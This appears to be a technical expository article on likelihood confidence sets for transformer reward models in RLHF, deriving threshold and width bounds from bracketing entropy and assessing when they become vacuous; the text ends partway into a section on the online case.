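# Covering and bracketing numbers of transformer reward models and the width of likelihood confidence sets

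## What is a likelihood confidence set for a reward model?

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers of large language models use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the language model is trained to produce responses that score highly. The reward model is fitted to a finite number of human comparisons, which many different functions fit about equally well. A likelihood confidence set contains every candidate function whose fit to the comparisons is close to the best available. In the standard theory, the allowed gap depends on the number of distinguishable candidates. Current reward models are transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models, and they can have tens of billions of adjustable parameters, so the number of candidates is very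 large.

### Comparisons and reward models

The data are n preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, two responses, and a label showing which response the annotator preferred. People often find comparing responses easier than scoring them, and do it more reliably, as the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) assembled 40 million pairs and used a curated 26 million of them to train eight reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

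The Bradley-Terry model links rewards to choices. If r(x, y) is the reward of response y to prompt x, then

Pr(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any real number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. The probabilities depend only on the difference in rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them, and the added constant can vary from prompt to prompt. Comparisons therefore can't determine the absolute level of a reward, however many are collected.

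This model makes strong assumptions about human choice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several, including that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, and that labels are independent across pairs, and says they often fail in practice. If annotators as a group favour A over B, B over C and C over A, no reward function of any size reproduces their choices.

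Developers build a transformer reward model from a trained language model by replacing its last layer, which scores each possible next token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the replacement as a linear map from the network's final internal state to a single number, and gives a range of sizes from 350 million to 70 billion parameters. In the usual arrangement, shown in *CRISP* (2026), the prompt and response go in as one sequence, the network's L layers turn the last token into a vector h of d numbers (d is the hidden width), and the reward is w·h + b. *CRISP* trains the whole network along with w and b. *OR Else* (2026) instead freezes a language model of about a billion parameters and trains only a small network on top, with roughly a million parameters, on 8,000 pairs. Throughout, P is the number of trainable parameters, so it is about a million for *OR Else*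 even though the full model is a thousand times larger.

Training maximises the likelihood, the probability that the reward function assigns to the labels the annotators actually gave. Writing yᵢ⁺ for the preferred response in pair i and yᵢ⁻ for the other, the log-likelihood of a reward function r is

ℓ(r) = Σᵢ log σ(r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − r(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻)).

This model is logistic regression on reward differences. The logarithms are natural, so ℓ(r) is measured in nats. A reward function that gives every response the same score assigns probability 1/2 to each label, so its log-likelihood is −log 2, about −0.693 nats, per pair. ℓ(r) is never above zero, and it is close to zero when the function assigns probability near 1 to every observed label.

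### The class and the confidence set

The reward class is the set of functions that a given architecture can produce as its trainable parameters range over all their permitted values, subject to constraints such as a cap on the size of the weights or on the range of the rewards. Freezing part of the network shrinks the class, and adding layers or loosening the caps enlarges it.

Theorems about confidence sets nearly always assume realizability, meaning that the true reward function r*, which generated the annotators' choices, belongs to the reward class. This requires both that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model for some reward and that the network can represent that reward. The second condition is slightly weaker than it looks because, as *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) points out, the class only needs to contain some function with the same reward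 differences as r*.

The first claim is harder to defend for the data that developers actually use. In the later, larger stage of their curation, Liu and colleagues kept pairs without relabelling when their best current reward model already agreed with the label, and had language models judge the rest. Their benchmark results suggest that this is an excellent way to clean a dataset. But the likelihood theory assumes that labels are independent draws from someone's preferences, and labels that survive such a filter are not.

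Let r̂ be the function in the class with the highest log-likelihood. The likelihood confidence set with threshold ζ is

C(ζ) = {r in the reward class : ℓ(r) ≥ ℓ(r̂) − ζ}.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) uses this construction for general reward classes, including neural networks. The threshold ζ is how far, in nats, a function's log-likelihood may fall below that of r̂. With ζ = 3, a function stays in the set as long as the observed labels are no more than e³, or about 20, times less probable under it than under r̂. This allowance is needed because r̂ was chosen from the whole class to maximize the likelihood of these labels, so some of its fit is due to chance. A threshold that is too small can exclude r*, while one that is too large admits functions that the data give good reason to reject.

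"Width" could mean either of two things here. One is the threshold ζ. The other is the diameter of the set, which measures how far two members can disagree about a reward difference:

largest value, over r and r′ in C(ζ), of [r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] − [r′(x, y) − r′(x, y′)].

*On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses separate symbols for the two quantities, and a small example shows why this is wise. Take a reward θ·φ(x, y), where φ is a fixed feature of the response, such as its length, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and θ is a single parameter in [−1, 1]. Suppose there are n = 1,000 preference pairs, the responses in each pair differ by 1 in φ, and the annotators split 500 to 500. The best estimate is θ = 0, and the log-likelihood falls by roughly nθ²/8 as θ moves away from it. A threshold of 3 nats then keeps every θ between −0.155 and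 0.155, so two members of the set can differ by up to 0.31 in the reward gap they assign to such a pair. With 100,000 evenly split pairs, the same threshold allows a difference of only 0.031.

If the two responses in every training pair instead have the same length, the labels give no information about θ. Every value in [−1, 1] fits equally well, so the confidence set is the whole interval even at ζ = 0, and the diameter for a pair whose features differ by 1 is 2, however large n becomes. The diameter therefore depends on which comparisons the annotators saw as well as on the threshold.

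Theorists want the whole set rather than just r̂ so that a learner can account for its uncertainty. With a fixed dataset, caution is the natural approach. For each policy (the rule for producing responses), Zhan and colleagues find the lowest value, over the set, of its expected reward minus that of a reference policy, and they choose the policy for which this value is highest. They subtract the reference policy's reward because comparisons don't determine absolute reward levels. A policy that depends on an untested quirk of r̂ scores badly because some other member of the set assigns it a low reward. When the learner can request new comparisons, optimism works better. The learner acts as though a favourable member of the set were the truth, and quickly finds out if it is wrong. The algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues requests the pair with the highest total of estimated rewards plus diameter.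 Including the diameter discourages comparing a response with itself, since the diameter is then zero. Both approaches have performance guarantees that weaken as the set grows.

### Counting a class of functions

A reward class usually contains infinitely many functions, most of them nearly identical to others. The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of functions such that every function in the class is within ε of at least one of them. The distance between two functions is the largest gap between their values on any input. The natural logarithm of N(ε) is called the metric entropy.

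For example, in the one-parameter reward θ·φ, φ has size at most 1, so changing θ changes the reward by no more than the same amount. It is therefore enough to cover the interval [−1, 1] that θ ranges over. Balakrishnan and Xu (2020), in *Advanced Statistical Theory I*, cover it with points 2ε apart, each covering a distance ε on either side. This takes 1/ε points, rounded up. At ε = 0.01, the cover has 100 functions and the metric entropy is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

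Suppose the model has P parameters and each governs its own kind of response, so that changing one cannot offset an error in another. The cover must then include every combination of the 100 choices for each parameter, which makes 100^P functions. The metric entropy is therefore 4.6P nats. Halving ε adds only 0.69 nats per parameter, while doubling P doubles the entropy.

Bracketing numbers, like covering numbers, measure the size of a function class, but with stricter control. A bracket is a pair of functions, one lower and one upper, and contains every function that lies between them on every input. The bracketing number N[](ε) is the smallest number of brackets that together contain the whole class, where the lower and upper functions of each bracket are at most ε apart. These functions need not belong to the class, as the lecture notes *Empirical processes* (2025) state. Brackets suit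 likelihood arguments because the upper function bounds the probability that any function in the bracket assigns to any label.

For preference data, the distinction between covering and bracketing numbers matters little. Each function g in an ε-cover gives a bracket with ends g − ε and g + ε, which are 2ε apart. The sigmoid's slope is at most 1/4, so two reward functions within ε of each other give preference probabilities within ε/2 of each other. Zhan and colleagues, who bracket the probabilities rather than the rewards, note that the two numbers are of the same order here because a label has only two possible values. More recent theory still uses this approach; *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) bounds its bracketing number by covering the parameter space.

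The threshold depends on the logarithm of these numbers. Suppose the class contains M functions. A wrong function may fit the labels better than r* by luck, but the chance that a particular one does so by ζ nats or more is at most e^(−ζ). The union bound states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that any of the M functions beats r* by that much is at most M·e^(−ζ). Setting this bound to 5% gives ζ = log(M/0.05), which is 7.6 nats for a hundred functions and 16.8 for a million, an increase of 9.2 nats for ten thousand times as many functions.

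Kakade notes in *Empirical Process Theory and Oracle Inequalities* that the union bound is fairly tight for independent events whose probabilities have a small sum, and loose for correlated events. In the extreme case where all M events are the same, the sum is M times the true probability. Neighbouring reward functions are close to that extreme, since θ = 0.500 and θ = 0.501 fit well by chance on almost exactly the same datasets. Covers and brackets partly correct for this by counting each neighbourhood once, and they also give infinite classes a finite count to use in place of M.

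### Vacuous bounds

A bound is vacuous if it is true but excludes nothing. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives the standard example, a guarantee that a classifier's error rate is below some figure greater than 100%. Classical measures of capacity often produce vacuous bounds for deep networks, and *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) attributes this to their enormous number of parameters. The same paper counts a bound on prediction loss as informative only if it is lower than the loss from random guessing.

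Confidence sets can fail in the same way when the threshold is too high. Setting w to zero in a transformer's output head gives every response the same score and a log-likelihood of −0.693n. No function's log-likelihood can exceed zero, so a threshold of 0.693n nats or more always admits this uninformative reward. A high enough threshold admits the entire class. For example, if rewards range from 0 to 5, no function loses more than about 5.01 nats on a single pair, so a threshold of 5.01n excludes nothing.

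For the 26 million pairs of Liu and colleagues, those two marks lie at about 18 million and 130 million nats. Their largest models have 8 billion parameters, which would come to 37 billion nats at the toy rate of 4.6 nats each. Real transformers may not follow this rate. Their parameters interact across layers, so a small change in one weight can have a large effect on the reward or none, and very different weights can compute the same function. The resolution of 0.01 was also arbitrary, and fine-tuning may explore only a small part of the class that the architecture permits. When P is in the billions, do the entropy, the threshold or the diameter still carry information about the true reward?

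## Why does the log bracketing number set the width?

To calculate whether those three quantities are informative at a given size, we need a threshold with numerical constants, which theorems in this area usually leave unspecified. Zhan and colleagues set ζ = c·log(N[](1/n)/δ), where δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts and c is a universal constant whose value they don't give. The formula shows how quickly the error falls as data accumulate, but not whether a bound at n = 1,000 is 0.3 or 30.

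The proof is short and gives small constants. It shows that the confidence set contains the true reward r* (containment) and that every reward in the set predicts the annotators' choices almost as r* does (closeness). Raising the threshold makes containment easier to guarantee but closeness harder, and the log bracketing number appears in both parts of the proof.

### Containment: the true reward is in the set

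Let z be a prompt together with its two responses, and let the outcome o be the response the annotator prefers. Let p_r(o|z) be the probability of that outcome under the Bradley-Terry model with reward r, and p*(o|z) its probability under r*. Each bracket bounds these preference probabilities between a lower function and an upper function u. For every z, the gaps between the two functions, summed over both outcomes, total at most ε.

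If r lies in the bracket, its two probabilities sum to 1, and u exceeds them by at most ε in total. Hence

u(1|z) + u(2|z) ≤ 1 + ε.

An upper function is therefore not quite a probability distribution, because its values are slightly too large.

Now compare u with the truth on a label that an annotator actually gives. The annotator picks outcome o with probability p*(o|z), so the average of the ratio u/p* is

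Σₒ p*(o|z) · u(o|z)/p*(o|z) = Σₒ u(o|z) ≤ 1 + ε.

The true probabilities cancel, so the likelihood ratio of u to the truth averages at most 1 + ε, however badly u describes the annotators. The labels are independent, so the product of the ratios over n pairs averages at most (1 + ε)^n, which is below e^(nε). At a resolution of ε = 1/n, this last bound is e, about 2.72.

Markov's inequality turns this average into a probability. It states that a non-negative quantity with average m reaches a level t with probability at most m/t. Take t = e·N[](1/n)/δ. The product for any one upper function reaches t with probability at most δ/N[](1/n). There are N[](1/n) upper functions, so by the union bound the chance that at least one of them reaches t is at most δ. In logarithms, with probability at least 1 − δ, every upper function satisfies

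Σᵢ log u(oᵢ|zᵢ) − ℓ(r*) < 1 + log(N[](1/n)/δ).

Each r in the class lies below one of these upper functions, so ℓ(r) can't exceed that function's total. The inequality therefore holds with ℓ(r) in place of the sum, for all r at once, including the best-fitting r̂. The log-likelihood of r* then falls short of the maximum by less than the right-hand side, and the confidence set contains r* when

ζ = 1 + log(N[](1/n)/δ).

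The single nat accounts for the excess in the upper functions. The failure probability contributes log(1/δ), which is 3 nats at 5% and 13.8 nats at one in a million, so even near-certainty adds little width. The rest is the bracketing entropy, which replaces the log M term for a class of M functions. The resolution 1/n is chosen for convenience. At any other ε the excess contributes nε nats, and a coarser grid can give a smaller width for large classes.

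The argument assumes that each label is a fresh draw from p* given its pair, and that p* comes from a reward in the class. It doesn't require the class to be smooth or convex, and it still holds if two settings of the weights compute the same function.

The pairs need not be independent. In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) analyse a learner that chooses each experiment based on earlier results. They take the average one step at a time, conditional on everything so far, and the factor of 1 + 1/n still holds at each step. The learner rebuilds its set after every observation, and r* should be in every one of these sets, so their union bound also runs over the rounds. Accordingly, the threshold in *Optimistic MLE* (2022) has the form c·log(n·N[](1/n)/δ), where n is the number of rounds of data. *Near-Optimal Partially Observable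 Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (2023) gives the finite case as log M + log(K/δ), for M candidate models and K rounds. The extra logarithm is small, at about 17 nats for 26 million rounds.

### Why a nearby function is not enough

Brackets and covers both replace an infinite class with a finite one, but a cover does not control log-likelihoods, because two probabilities can be close while their logarithms are far apart. Suppose a cover of the preference probabilities has a resolution of 0.001, and its nearest member to p_r gives some outcome a probability of 0.000001 where p_r gives 0.0009. These are within 0.001 of each other, but if that outcome occurs, the log-likelihoods differ by log 900, or 6.8 nats, on a single pair. If the cover's member gives the outcome zero probability, the difference is infinite. So limiting how much chance can raise the likelihoods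 of the functions in the cover does not limit how much it can raise those of nearby functions.

An upper bracket u avoids this problem because the proof needs an inequality in only one direction. Since u is at least p_r everywhere, log u is at least log p_r, however small u and p_r are. The proof must also account for the excess of u over a true distribution, but this excess enters through its sum, not its logarithm.

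Liu, Chung and colleagues use tables of probabilities as their models, and they build their upper functions by rounding every entry up to the next multiple of a small step. The likelihood of any sequence of observations is a sum of products of these entries, so rounding up never lowers it. In a transformer, raising a weight may raise the preference probability for one pair and lower it for another, so the rounding has to be applied to the output instead of the weights.

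Another remedy is to keep all probabilities away from zero. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), which studies how well a learner can imitate an expert from recorded behaviour, uses ordinary covers and assumes that every policy in its class gives every action a probability of at least γ. It needs this floor because it measures error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, an average log-ratio that becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to something that happens. The paper's bound depends on γ only through logarithms, so the floor can shrink as fast as 1/n without loosening the bound much.

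Bounded rewards guarantee such a floor. If rewards lie between 0 and 5, no preference probability is below σ(−5), about 0.0067. Two probabilities above that floor and within ε of each other have logarithms within about 150ε, so a cover 150 times finer can replace brackets. In a class whose entropy grows by 0.69 nats per parameter with each halving of ε, the finer cover increases the entropy by about 5 nats per parameter.

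### From a cover of rewards to brackets of probabilities

Covering the rewards themselves is cheaper still. If g is within ε of r on every prompt and response, the sigmoid's slope of at most 1/4 keeps their preference probabilities within ε/2 of each other, as noted earlier. Take the probabilities under g and add ε/2 to both outcomes for the upper function, then subtract ε/2 from both for the lower one. The gap is ε for each outcome and 2ε in total. A uniform ε-cover of the rewards therefore gives 2ε-brackets of the preference probabilities, and

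N[](1/n) ≤ N(1/(2n)).

For linear rewards, Zhan and colleagues also widen a cover of the probabilities into brackets, but they bound the change in probability through exponentials instead of the sigmoid's slope. For small changes in the reward, their bound is about four times larger. This doesn't affect the rate they wanted to establish, but it adds log 4, or about 1.4 nats, per parameter when computing an actual threshold.

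A uniform cover of the rewards is enough for containment, without brackets. Replacing r by g changes each reward difference by at most 2ε, and log σ has a slope between 0 and 1, so the log-likelihood changes by at most 2ε per pair. With ε = 1/(2n), the total change over n pairs is at most one nat, which gives the same threshold.

Such a cover does need bounded rewards, because no finite cover comes within ε of rewards that can be arbitrarily large. Brackets of probabilities can remain finite in some of these cases. Suppose the reward is θ·φ, where θ can be any real number and φ is 1 if the response contains a refusal and 0 otherwise. No finite set of values comes within ε of every possible θ, but the preference probability still lies between 0 and 1, and about 2/ε brackets are enough. For classes with a cap on the reward, like those that Zhan and colleagues assume, the choice between covers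 and brackets mostly affects the details of the calculation.

The one-parameter reward from earlier, with θ and φ both between −1 and 1, shows what the formula gives in practice. With n = 1,000, the cover needs a resolution of 1/2,000 and has 2,000 functions. At δ = 5%,

ζ = 1 + log(2,000/0.05) ≈ 11.6 nats.

If the annotators split 500 to 500 on pairs whose features differ by 1, the threshold of 11.6 nats gives the interval from −0.30 to 0.30. Classical large-sample theory for a single parameter would use a threshold of about 1.9 nats for 95% confidence, which would give the interval from −0.12 to 0.12. A threshold below 11.6 nats might also be enough, since the proof shows only that 11.6 is sufficient.

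### Closeness: every member predicts nearly the true preferences

Containment alone is easy to achieve, since an infinite threshold keeps r* in the set by keeping everything. The second half of the proof limits what else gets in. It measures the distance between two predictions p and q for the same pair by the squared Hellinger distance,

H²(p, q) = ½[(√p₁ − √q₁)² + (√p₂ − √q₂)²],

where the subscripts stand for the two outcomes. The distance is 0 for identical predictions and 1 for predictions that put all their probability on opposite outcomes. Between a 50% and a 60% preference it is 0.005, between 50% and 73% it is 0.028, and between 50% and 95% it is 0.15.

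The plain likelihood ratio doesn't help here, because its average is about 1 for good and bad functions alike. When p is a proper distribution, the average of the ratio's square root is smaller the further p is from the truth. Over labels drawn from p*, the average of √(p/p*) is √(p₁p*₁) + √(p₂p*₂), which equals 1 − H²(p, p*). Over n pairs, the average of the product is therefore at most e^(−nH²).

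Markov's inequality then bounds the probability that any single wrong function has a high likelihood relative to the truth. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University attribute the result to Wong and Shen. On the scale used here, the function's likelihood is at least e^(−nH²) times that of the truth with probability at most e^(−nH²/2). If annotators prefer one response 73% of the time and a reward function predicts 50%, then after 1,000 pairs its log-likelihood is at least 28 nats below that of r*, except with a probability of less than one in a million.

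To cover the whole class, repeat the calculation with upper functions. The values of u sum to as much as 1 + ε, so the average of √(u/p*) is at most 1 + ε/2 − H²(u, p*). Write H̄² for the mean of H² over the n pairs. Markov's inequality and the union bound, again at ε = 1/n, show that with probability at least 1 − δ every upper function satisfies

n·H̄²(u, p*) ≤ ½ + log(N[](1/n)/δ) + ½ Σᵢ log[p*(oᵢ|zᵢ)/u(oᵢ|zᵢ)].

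Let r be a member of the confidence set and u the upper function above it. Because u is at least p_r, the last sum is at most ℓ(r*) − ℓ(r). Membership means that ℓ(r) ≥ ℓ(r̂) − ζ, and ℓ(r̂) ≥ ℓ(r*) because r̂ is the best fit in a class that includes r*. The sum is therefore at most ζ, and

n·H̄²(u, p*) ≤ ½ + log(N[](1/n)/δ) + ζ/2.

It remains to get from u back to r. The triangle inequality for the unsquared distance gives H²(p_r, p*) ≤ 2H²(u, p*) + 2H²(p_r, u). The last term is at most ε, because (√a − √b)² never exceeds |a − b|. Doubling the previous bound and adding n·ε = 1 gives, for every member of the set,

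H̄²(p_r, p*) ≤ [ζ + 2 log(N[](1/n)/δ) + 2]/n.

With the threshold from the first half, this becomes

H̄²(p_r, p*) ≤ 3[1 + log(N[](1/n)/δ)]/n.

Containment and closeness each fail with probability at most δ, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The mean can be taken over the training pairs. If the developers drew those pairs independently from one distribution, the same calculation also works for the mean over that distribution. It doesn't work for other kinds of pairs, such as those containing responses that only a later policy would produce.

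About half of the factor 3 comes from using brackets. With M candidates and no brackets, ζ = log(M/δ) is enough for containment, and closeness holds with 1.5 log(M/δ)/n. For r̂ alone, which needs no allowance for ζ, the bound is log(M/δ)/n. This agrees with the theorem for finite classes in *FLAMBE* (2020), a paper on learning models of an environment. That theorem has 2 log(M/δ), on a scale where the squared distance runs from 0 to 2.

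In the one-parameter example, the closeness bound is 3 × 11.6/1,000, or 0.035. For two outcomes, the squared difference in preference probability is at most twice the squared Hellinger distance, so the root-mean-square error in predicted preferences is at most 26 percentage points. The actual set is narrower, with its two ends, θ = −0.30 and θ = 0.30, only 0.012 apart in squared Hellinger distance. For this threshold, the closeness bound is therefore about three times the actual distance even if the truth is at one end and the chosen member is at the other.

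Training rarely finds the exact maximum of the likelihood. If a trained reward model's log-likelihood is Δ nats below that of r̂ and the developers measure ζ from the trained model, the set grows, so containment still holds. The bound on the squared distance rises by Δ/n. A shortfall of 0.01 nats per pair, which would be hard to notice on a loss curve, adds 0.01 to that bound.

### Where the argument comes from

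Statisticians developed this proof for estimating probability densities. *Probability Inequalities for Likelihood Ratios and Convergence Rates of Sieve MLEs* (Wong and Shen, 1995) considers all densities in a class that are at least a Hellinger distance ε from the truth. It shows that the largest likelihood ratio among them is exponentially small, with an exponent proportional to nε², provided only that ε exceeds a value determined by the Hellinger bracketing entropy. The paper also lets the resolution vary with the size of the class, whereas the simple proof fixes it at 1/n.

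Later papers more often cite Sara van de Geer's book *Empirical Processes in M-Estimation* (2000). *FLAMBE* credits the book's seventh chapter for the version with independent data, and describes the result as "under-utilized in machine learning". *FLAMBE* extends the result to let each new input depend on earlier data, using a method inspired by Tong Zhang's 2006 work. The method compares the real dataset with an imagined second one, in which the inputs have the same conditional distributions but the outcomes are fresh draws.

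*FLAMBE* uses the theorem to show that a single estimate is accurate. Liu, Chung and colleagues use the same tools to build a confidence set of models whose likelihood is close to the maximum. Their agent sees only part of its environment's state and acts on the most favourable model in the set. They call the containment half "rather standard", citing van de Geer, and take the closeness half largely from *FLAMBE*. Their count is specific to tables of probabilities. *Optimistic MLE* replaces it with a general bracketing number and notes that the proofs are otherwise unchanged.

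Zhan and colleagues then applied the argument to human preferences, citing Liu, Chung and colleagues for closeness. Bracketing is easier in this setting. In the earlier work an outcome is a whole sequence of observations, and bracketing its distribution takes some care. A preference label has only two possible values, so adding a constant to both probabilities is enough, and the remaining step is to count the rewards.

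### Two tests for a vacuous bound

A squared Hellinger distance never exceeds 1. The closeness bound is therefore vacuous once

3[1 + log(N[](1/n)/δ)] > n,

which happens when the threshold passes a third of a nat per pair.

The other test concerns the set itself. As shown earlier, the constant reward, which predicts a fair coin flip for every pair, is in the set whatever the annotators chose once

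ζ ≥ n ln 2 ≈ 0.693n.

When the confidence set's width is between 1/3 and 0.693 nats per pair, the theorem no longer limits how far any member can be from r*, though the set may still exclude the constant reward on the actual data.

Both tests are lenient. A constant reward predicts a coin flip for every comparison, and the squared Hellinger distance between a coin flip and the true preference is at most 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, which occurs when one response is always preferred. A closeness bound above 0.293 therefore can't rule out the constant reward, and the bound reaches that level when the threshold is only 0.098n.

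The table applies these marks to the 26 million curated pairs behind Skywork-Reward-V2 and to the toy class in which each of P parameters controls its own kind of response, with 1,000 pairs and δ = 5%. The entropy of the toy class is at most P·log 2,000, or 7.6 nats per parameter.

| What happens | Threshold ζ | With 26 million pairs | Toy class, 1,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness bound can no longer exclude the constant reward | 0.098n | 2.5 million nats | 13 parameters |
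| Closeness bound exceeds 1 | 0.333n | 8.7 million nats | 44 parameters |
| Constant reward is in the set for any labels | 0.693n | 18 million nats | 91 parameters |

The data can be informative even when the theorem's bound is vacuous. With 44 parameters and 1,000 pairs spread evenly among them, each parameter has about 23 comparisons of its own. If the features in each pair differ by 1, ordinary logistic regression would estimate each parameter with a standard error of roughly 0.4, which is crude but still informative for a parameter that ranges from −1 to 1.

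In practice, the constant reward can enter the confidence set at a ζ well below 0.693n, because r̂ doesn't fit the labels perfectly. It enters when ζ ≥ ℓ(r̂) + n ln 2, which a developer can check from the training loss. A model that assigns 75% probability to one response in every pair, and is right three times in four, has a loss of 0.56 nats per pair. The constant reward then enters at 0.13n, or 3.4 million nats for 26 million pairs. A network large enough to memorise its labels has a loss near zero, which raises the threshold back to about 0.693n without making the model any better.

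The cautious learner described earlier maximises its worst-case advantage over a reference policy. Under the constant reward, every policy has an advantage of zero, so once the confidence set contains that reward, no policy has a worst-case advantage above zero. The reference policy achieves zero, so returning it unchanged is an optimal choice.

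## What does a wide set cost the learned policy?

Once the constant reward is in the set, the cautious learner gains nothing by leaving its reference policy. Even with a narrower set, the learned policy can fall short of a good policy, and Zhan and colleagues bound this shortfall for FREEHAND, their algorithm for this learner. Their bound depends on the entropy and on two other quantities that can matter more: how well the comparisons cover the responses of a good policy, and how little information a label gives when one response is clearly better.

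### FREEHAND and its guarantee

For a policy π, let A_r(π) be the expected reward of its responses under r, minus the expected reward of responses from a reference distribution. FREEHAND returns the policy π̂ that maximises

w(π) = the smallest A_r(π) over all r in the confidence set.

The theorem compares π̂ with a target policy π_tar, which can be the best possible policy or any other. Write A* for the advantage under the true reward r*. If the set contains r*, then w(π̂) ≤ A*(π̂). Since π̂ maximises w, we also have w(π̂) ≥ w(π_tar). Together these give

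A*(π_tar) − A*(π̂) ≤ A*(π_tar) − w(π_tar).

The left side is how much worse π̂ is than the target policy. The right side is how far one member of the set underestimates the target's advantage, and it doesn't involve π̂. The data therefore have to cover the target policy but not whatever policy the optimisation finds.

Members of the set are accurate on the training pairs, and the concentrability coefficient C converts that accuracy into accuracy about the target:

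C = the largest value, over r in the class, of [A*(π_tar) − A_r(π_tar)] / (root-mean-square error of r's reward differences on training pairs),

or zero if the ratio is never positive. In the one-parameter example, suppose the training pairs differ by 1 in the feature φ, and the target's responses average 0.5 higher in φ than the reference responses. Then C is at most 0.5. If the two responses in every training pair have the same φ, the denominator is zero and C can be infinite.

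With the threshold c·log(N[](1/n)/δ) given earlier, the theorem states that with probability at least 1 − δ

A*(π_tar) − A*(π̂) ≤ √(c′·C²κ²·log(N[](1/n)/δ)/n),

where c′ is another unspecified constant and κ depends on the range of the rewards. Doubling the entropy requires about twice as many pairs for the same guarantee, while doubling C or κ requires four times as many.

If the target is the reference policy, C is zero, so π̂ is guaranteed to be at least as good as the reference, no matter how large the entropy or how wide the set. For this reason, Zhan and colleagues recommend using one of the data's response distributions as the reference. The guarantee is modest, since returning the reference unchanged would also satisfy it.

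Finding π̂ is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest a practical version that replaces the constraint with a penalty on poorly fitting rewards, and trains the policy and a reward function against each other. Their theorem applies to the constrained version.

### From preference probabilities to rewards

The closeness result bounds the mean squared Hellinger distance of every member of the set by 3ζ/n, with ζ = 1 + log(N[](1/n)/δ). This limits the error in predicted preferences, but a policy's quality depends on rewards. Zhan and colleagues use the slope of the sigmoid to convert preference error into reward error. If the slope is at least 1/κ over the range of possible reward differences, an error of 0.01 in a preference probability corresponds to an error of at most 0.01κ in the reward difference.

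For reward differences between −R and R, the slope is smallest at the two ends. Wu and Sun (2023), in *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization*, give the resulting formula:

κ = 2 + e^R + e^(−R).

This is about 5 at R = 1, 150 at R = 5 and 22,000 at R = 10. It grows so quickly because labels become nearly certain when the difference in reward is large. Annotators choose the worse response in about 67 of 10,000 comparisons when the difference is 5 and in about 25 when it is 6, so telling those two differences apart takes many labels. Differences of 0 and 1 are much easier to distinguish because the counts are 5,000 and about 2,700.

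Since the squared error in a preference probability is at most twice the squared Hellinger distance, the mean squared error in reward differences is at most 6κ²ζ/n, and

A*(π_tar) − A*(π̂) ≤ Cκ·√(6ζ/n).

This is FREEHAND's guarantee with its constants filled in, for pairs drawn independently from one distribution. It holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ.

Going through probabilities wastes a factor of √κ. For two reward differences a and b, the squared Hellinger distance between their predictions satisfies

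1 − (1 − H²)² = [cosh((a − b)/2) − 1] / [2·cosh(a/2)·cosh(b/2)].

The left side is at most 2H². On the right, the numerator is at least (a − b)²/8, and the denominator is at most κ/2 because 4·cosh²(R/2) = κ. Hence (a − b)² ≤ 8κH², and the guarantee improves to

A*(π_tar) − A*(π̂) ≤ C·√(24κζ/n).

At R = 5 this bound is about six times smaller. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) also obtains √κ in place of κ for linear rewards. The remaining √κ is unavoidable in the worst case. If every training pair has a true reward difference of 5, the Fisher information per label about that difference is only 1/150.

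The same reward bound can give very different values of κ in different papers. Zhan and colleagues bound rewards between 0 and a maximum, so a maximum of 5 gives R = 5. Ben Yahmed and colleagues bound them between −S and S, so S = 5 gives R = 10 and a κ about 150 times larger.

If rewards add up over the steps of a long task, R can grow with the number of steps, and κ can grow exponentially with R. Zhan and colleagues avoid this in a variant where annotators compare single actions. In that variant, κ depends on how much one action can change the total reward, which may be far less than R.

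### Coverage over whole responses

If the reference is the distribution of the second response in each pair, C is at most √C_tr, where C_tr is the largest ratio of a whole response's probability under the target policy to its probability under the distribution of first responses. The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the target policy gives each token of a 200-token response 1.05 times the probability that the distribution of first responses does, the ratio for that response is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000, which allows C to be as large as about 130.

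C is often well below this limit, because it depends only on errors that some function in the class can make. It reaches the limit when the class contains every possible function. Enlarging the reward class can therefore hurt by raising both the entropy and C.

Zhan and colleagues show with an example that covering each step separately isn't enough. There are two actions, and only the last two steps affect the reward. Every recorded sequence uses action 1 at one of these steps and action 2 at the other, and the data include both actions at both steps. One candidate reward gives 1 point for each use of action 1 at these steps and nothing for action 2, and the other does the reverse. Every recorded sequence earns exactly 1 point under both candidates, so they can't be distinguished by comparing recorded sequences, however many comparisons there are. The best policy under one candidate earns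 2 points under that candidate and 0 under the other.

Zhan and colleagues also prove that, for any learning method and large enough n, there are problems with whole-response coverage C_tr on which the expected shortfall is at least of order √((C_tr − 1)/n). A better proof therefore could not remove the dependence on coverage from their theorem, at least for the hardest problems.

### The radius in the online case

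When the learner chooses which pairs to show annotators, it can improve coverage itself. GINOP, the algorithm of Ben Yahmed and colleagues, does this with a likelihood confidence set that it rebuilds each round. At round t the threshold is

ζ_t = 5/2 + 60(2S + 1)·log(N·(e + log(1 + t))/δ).

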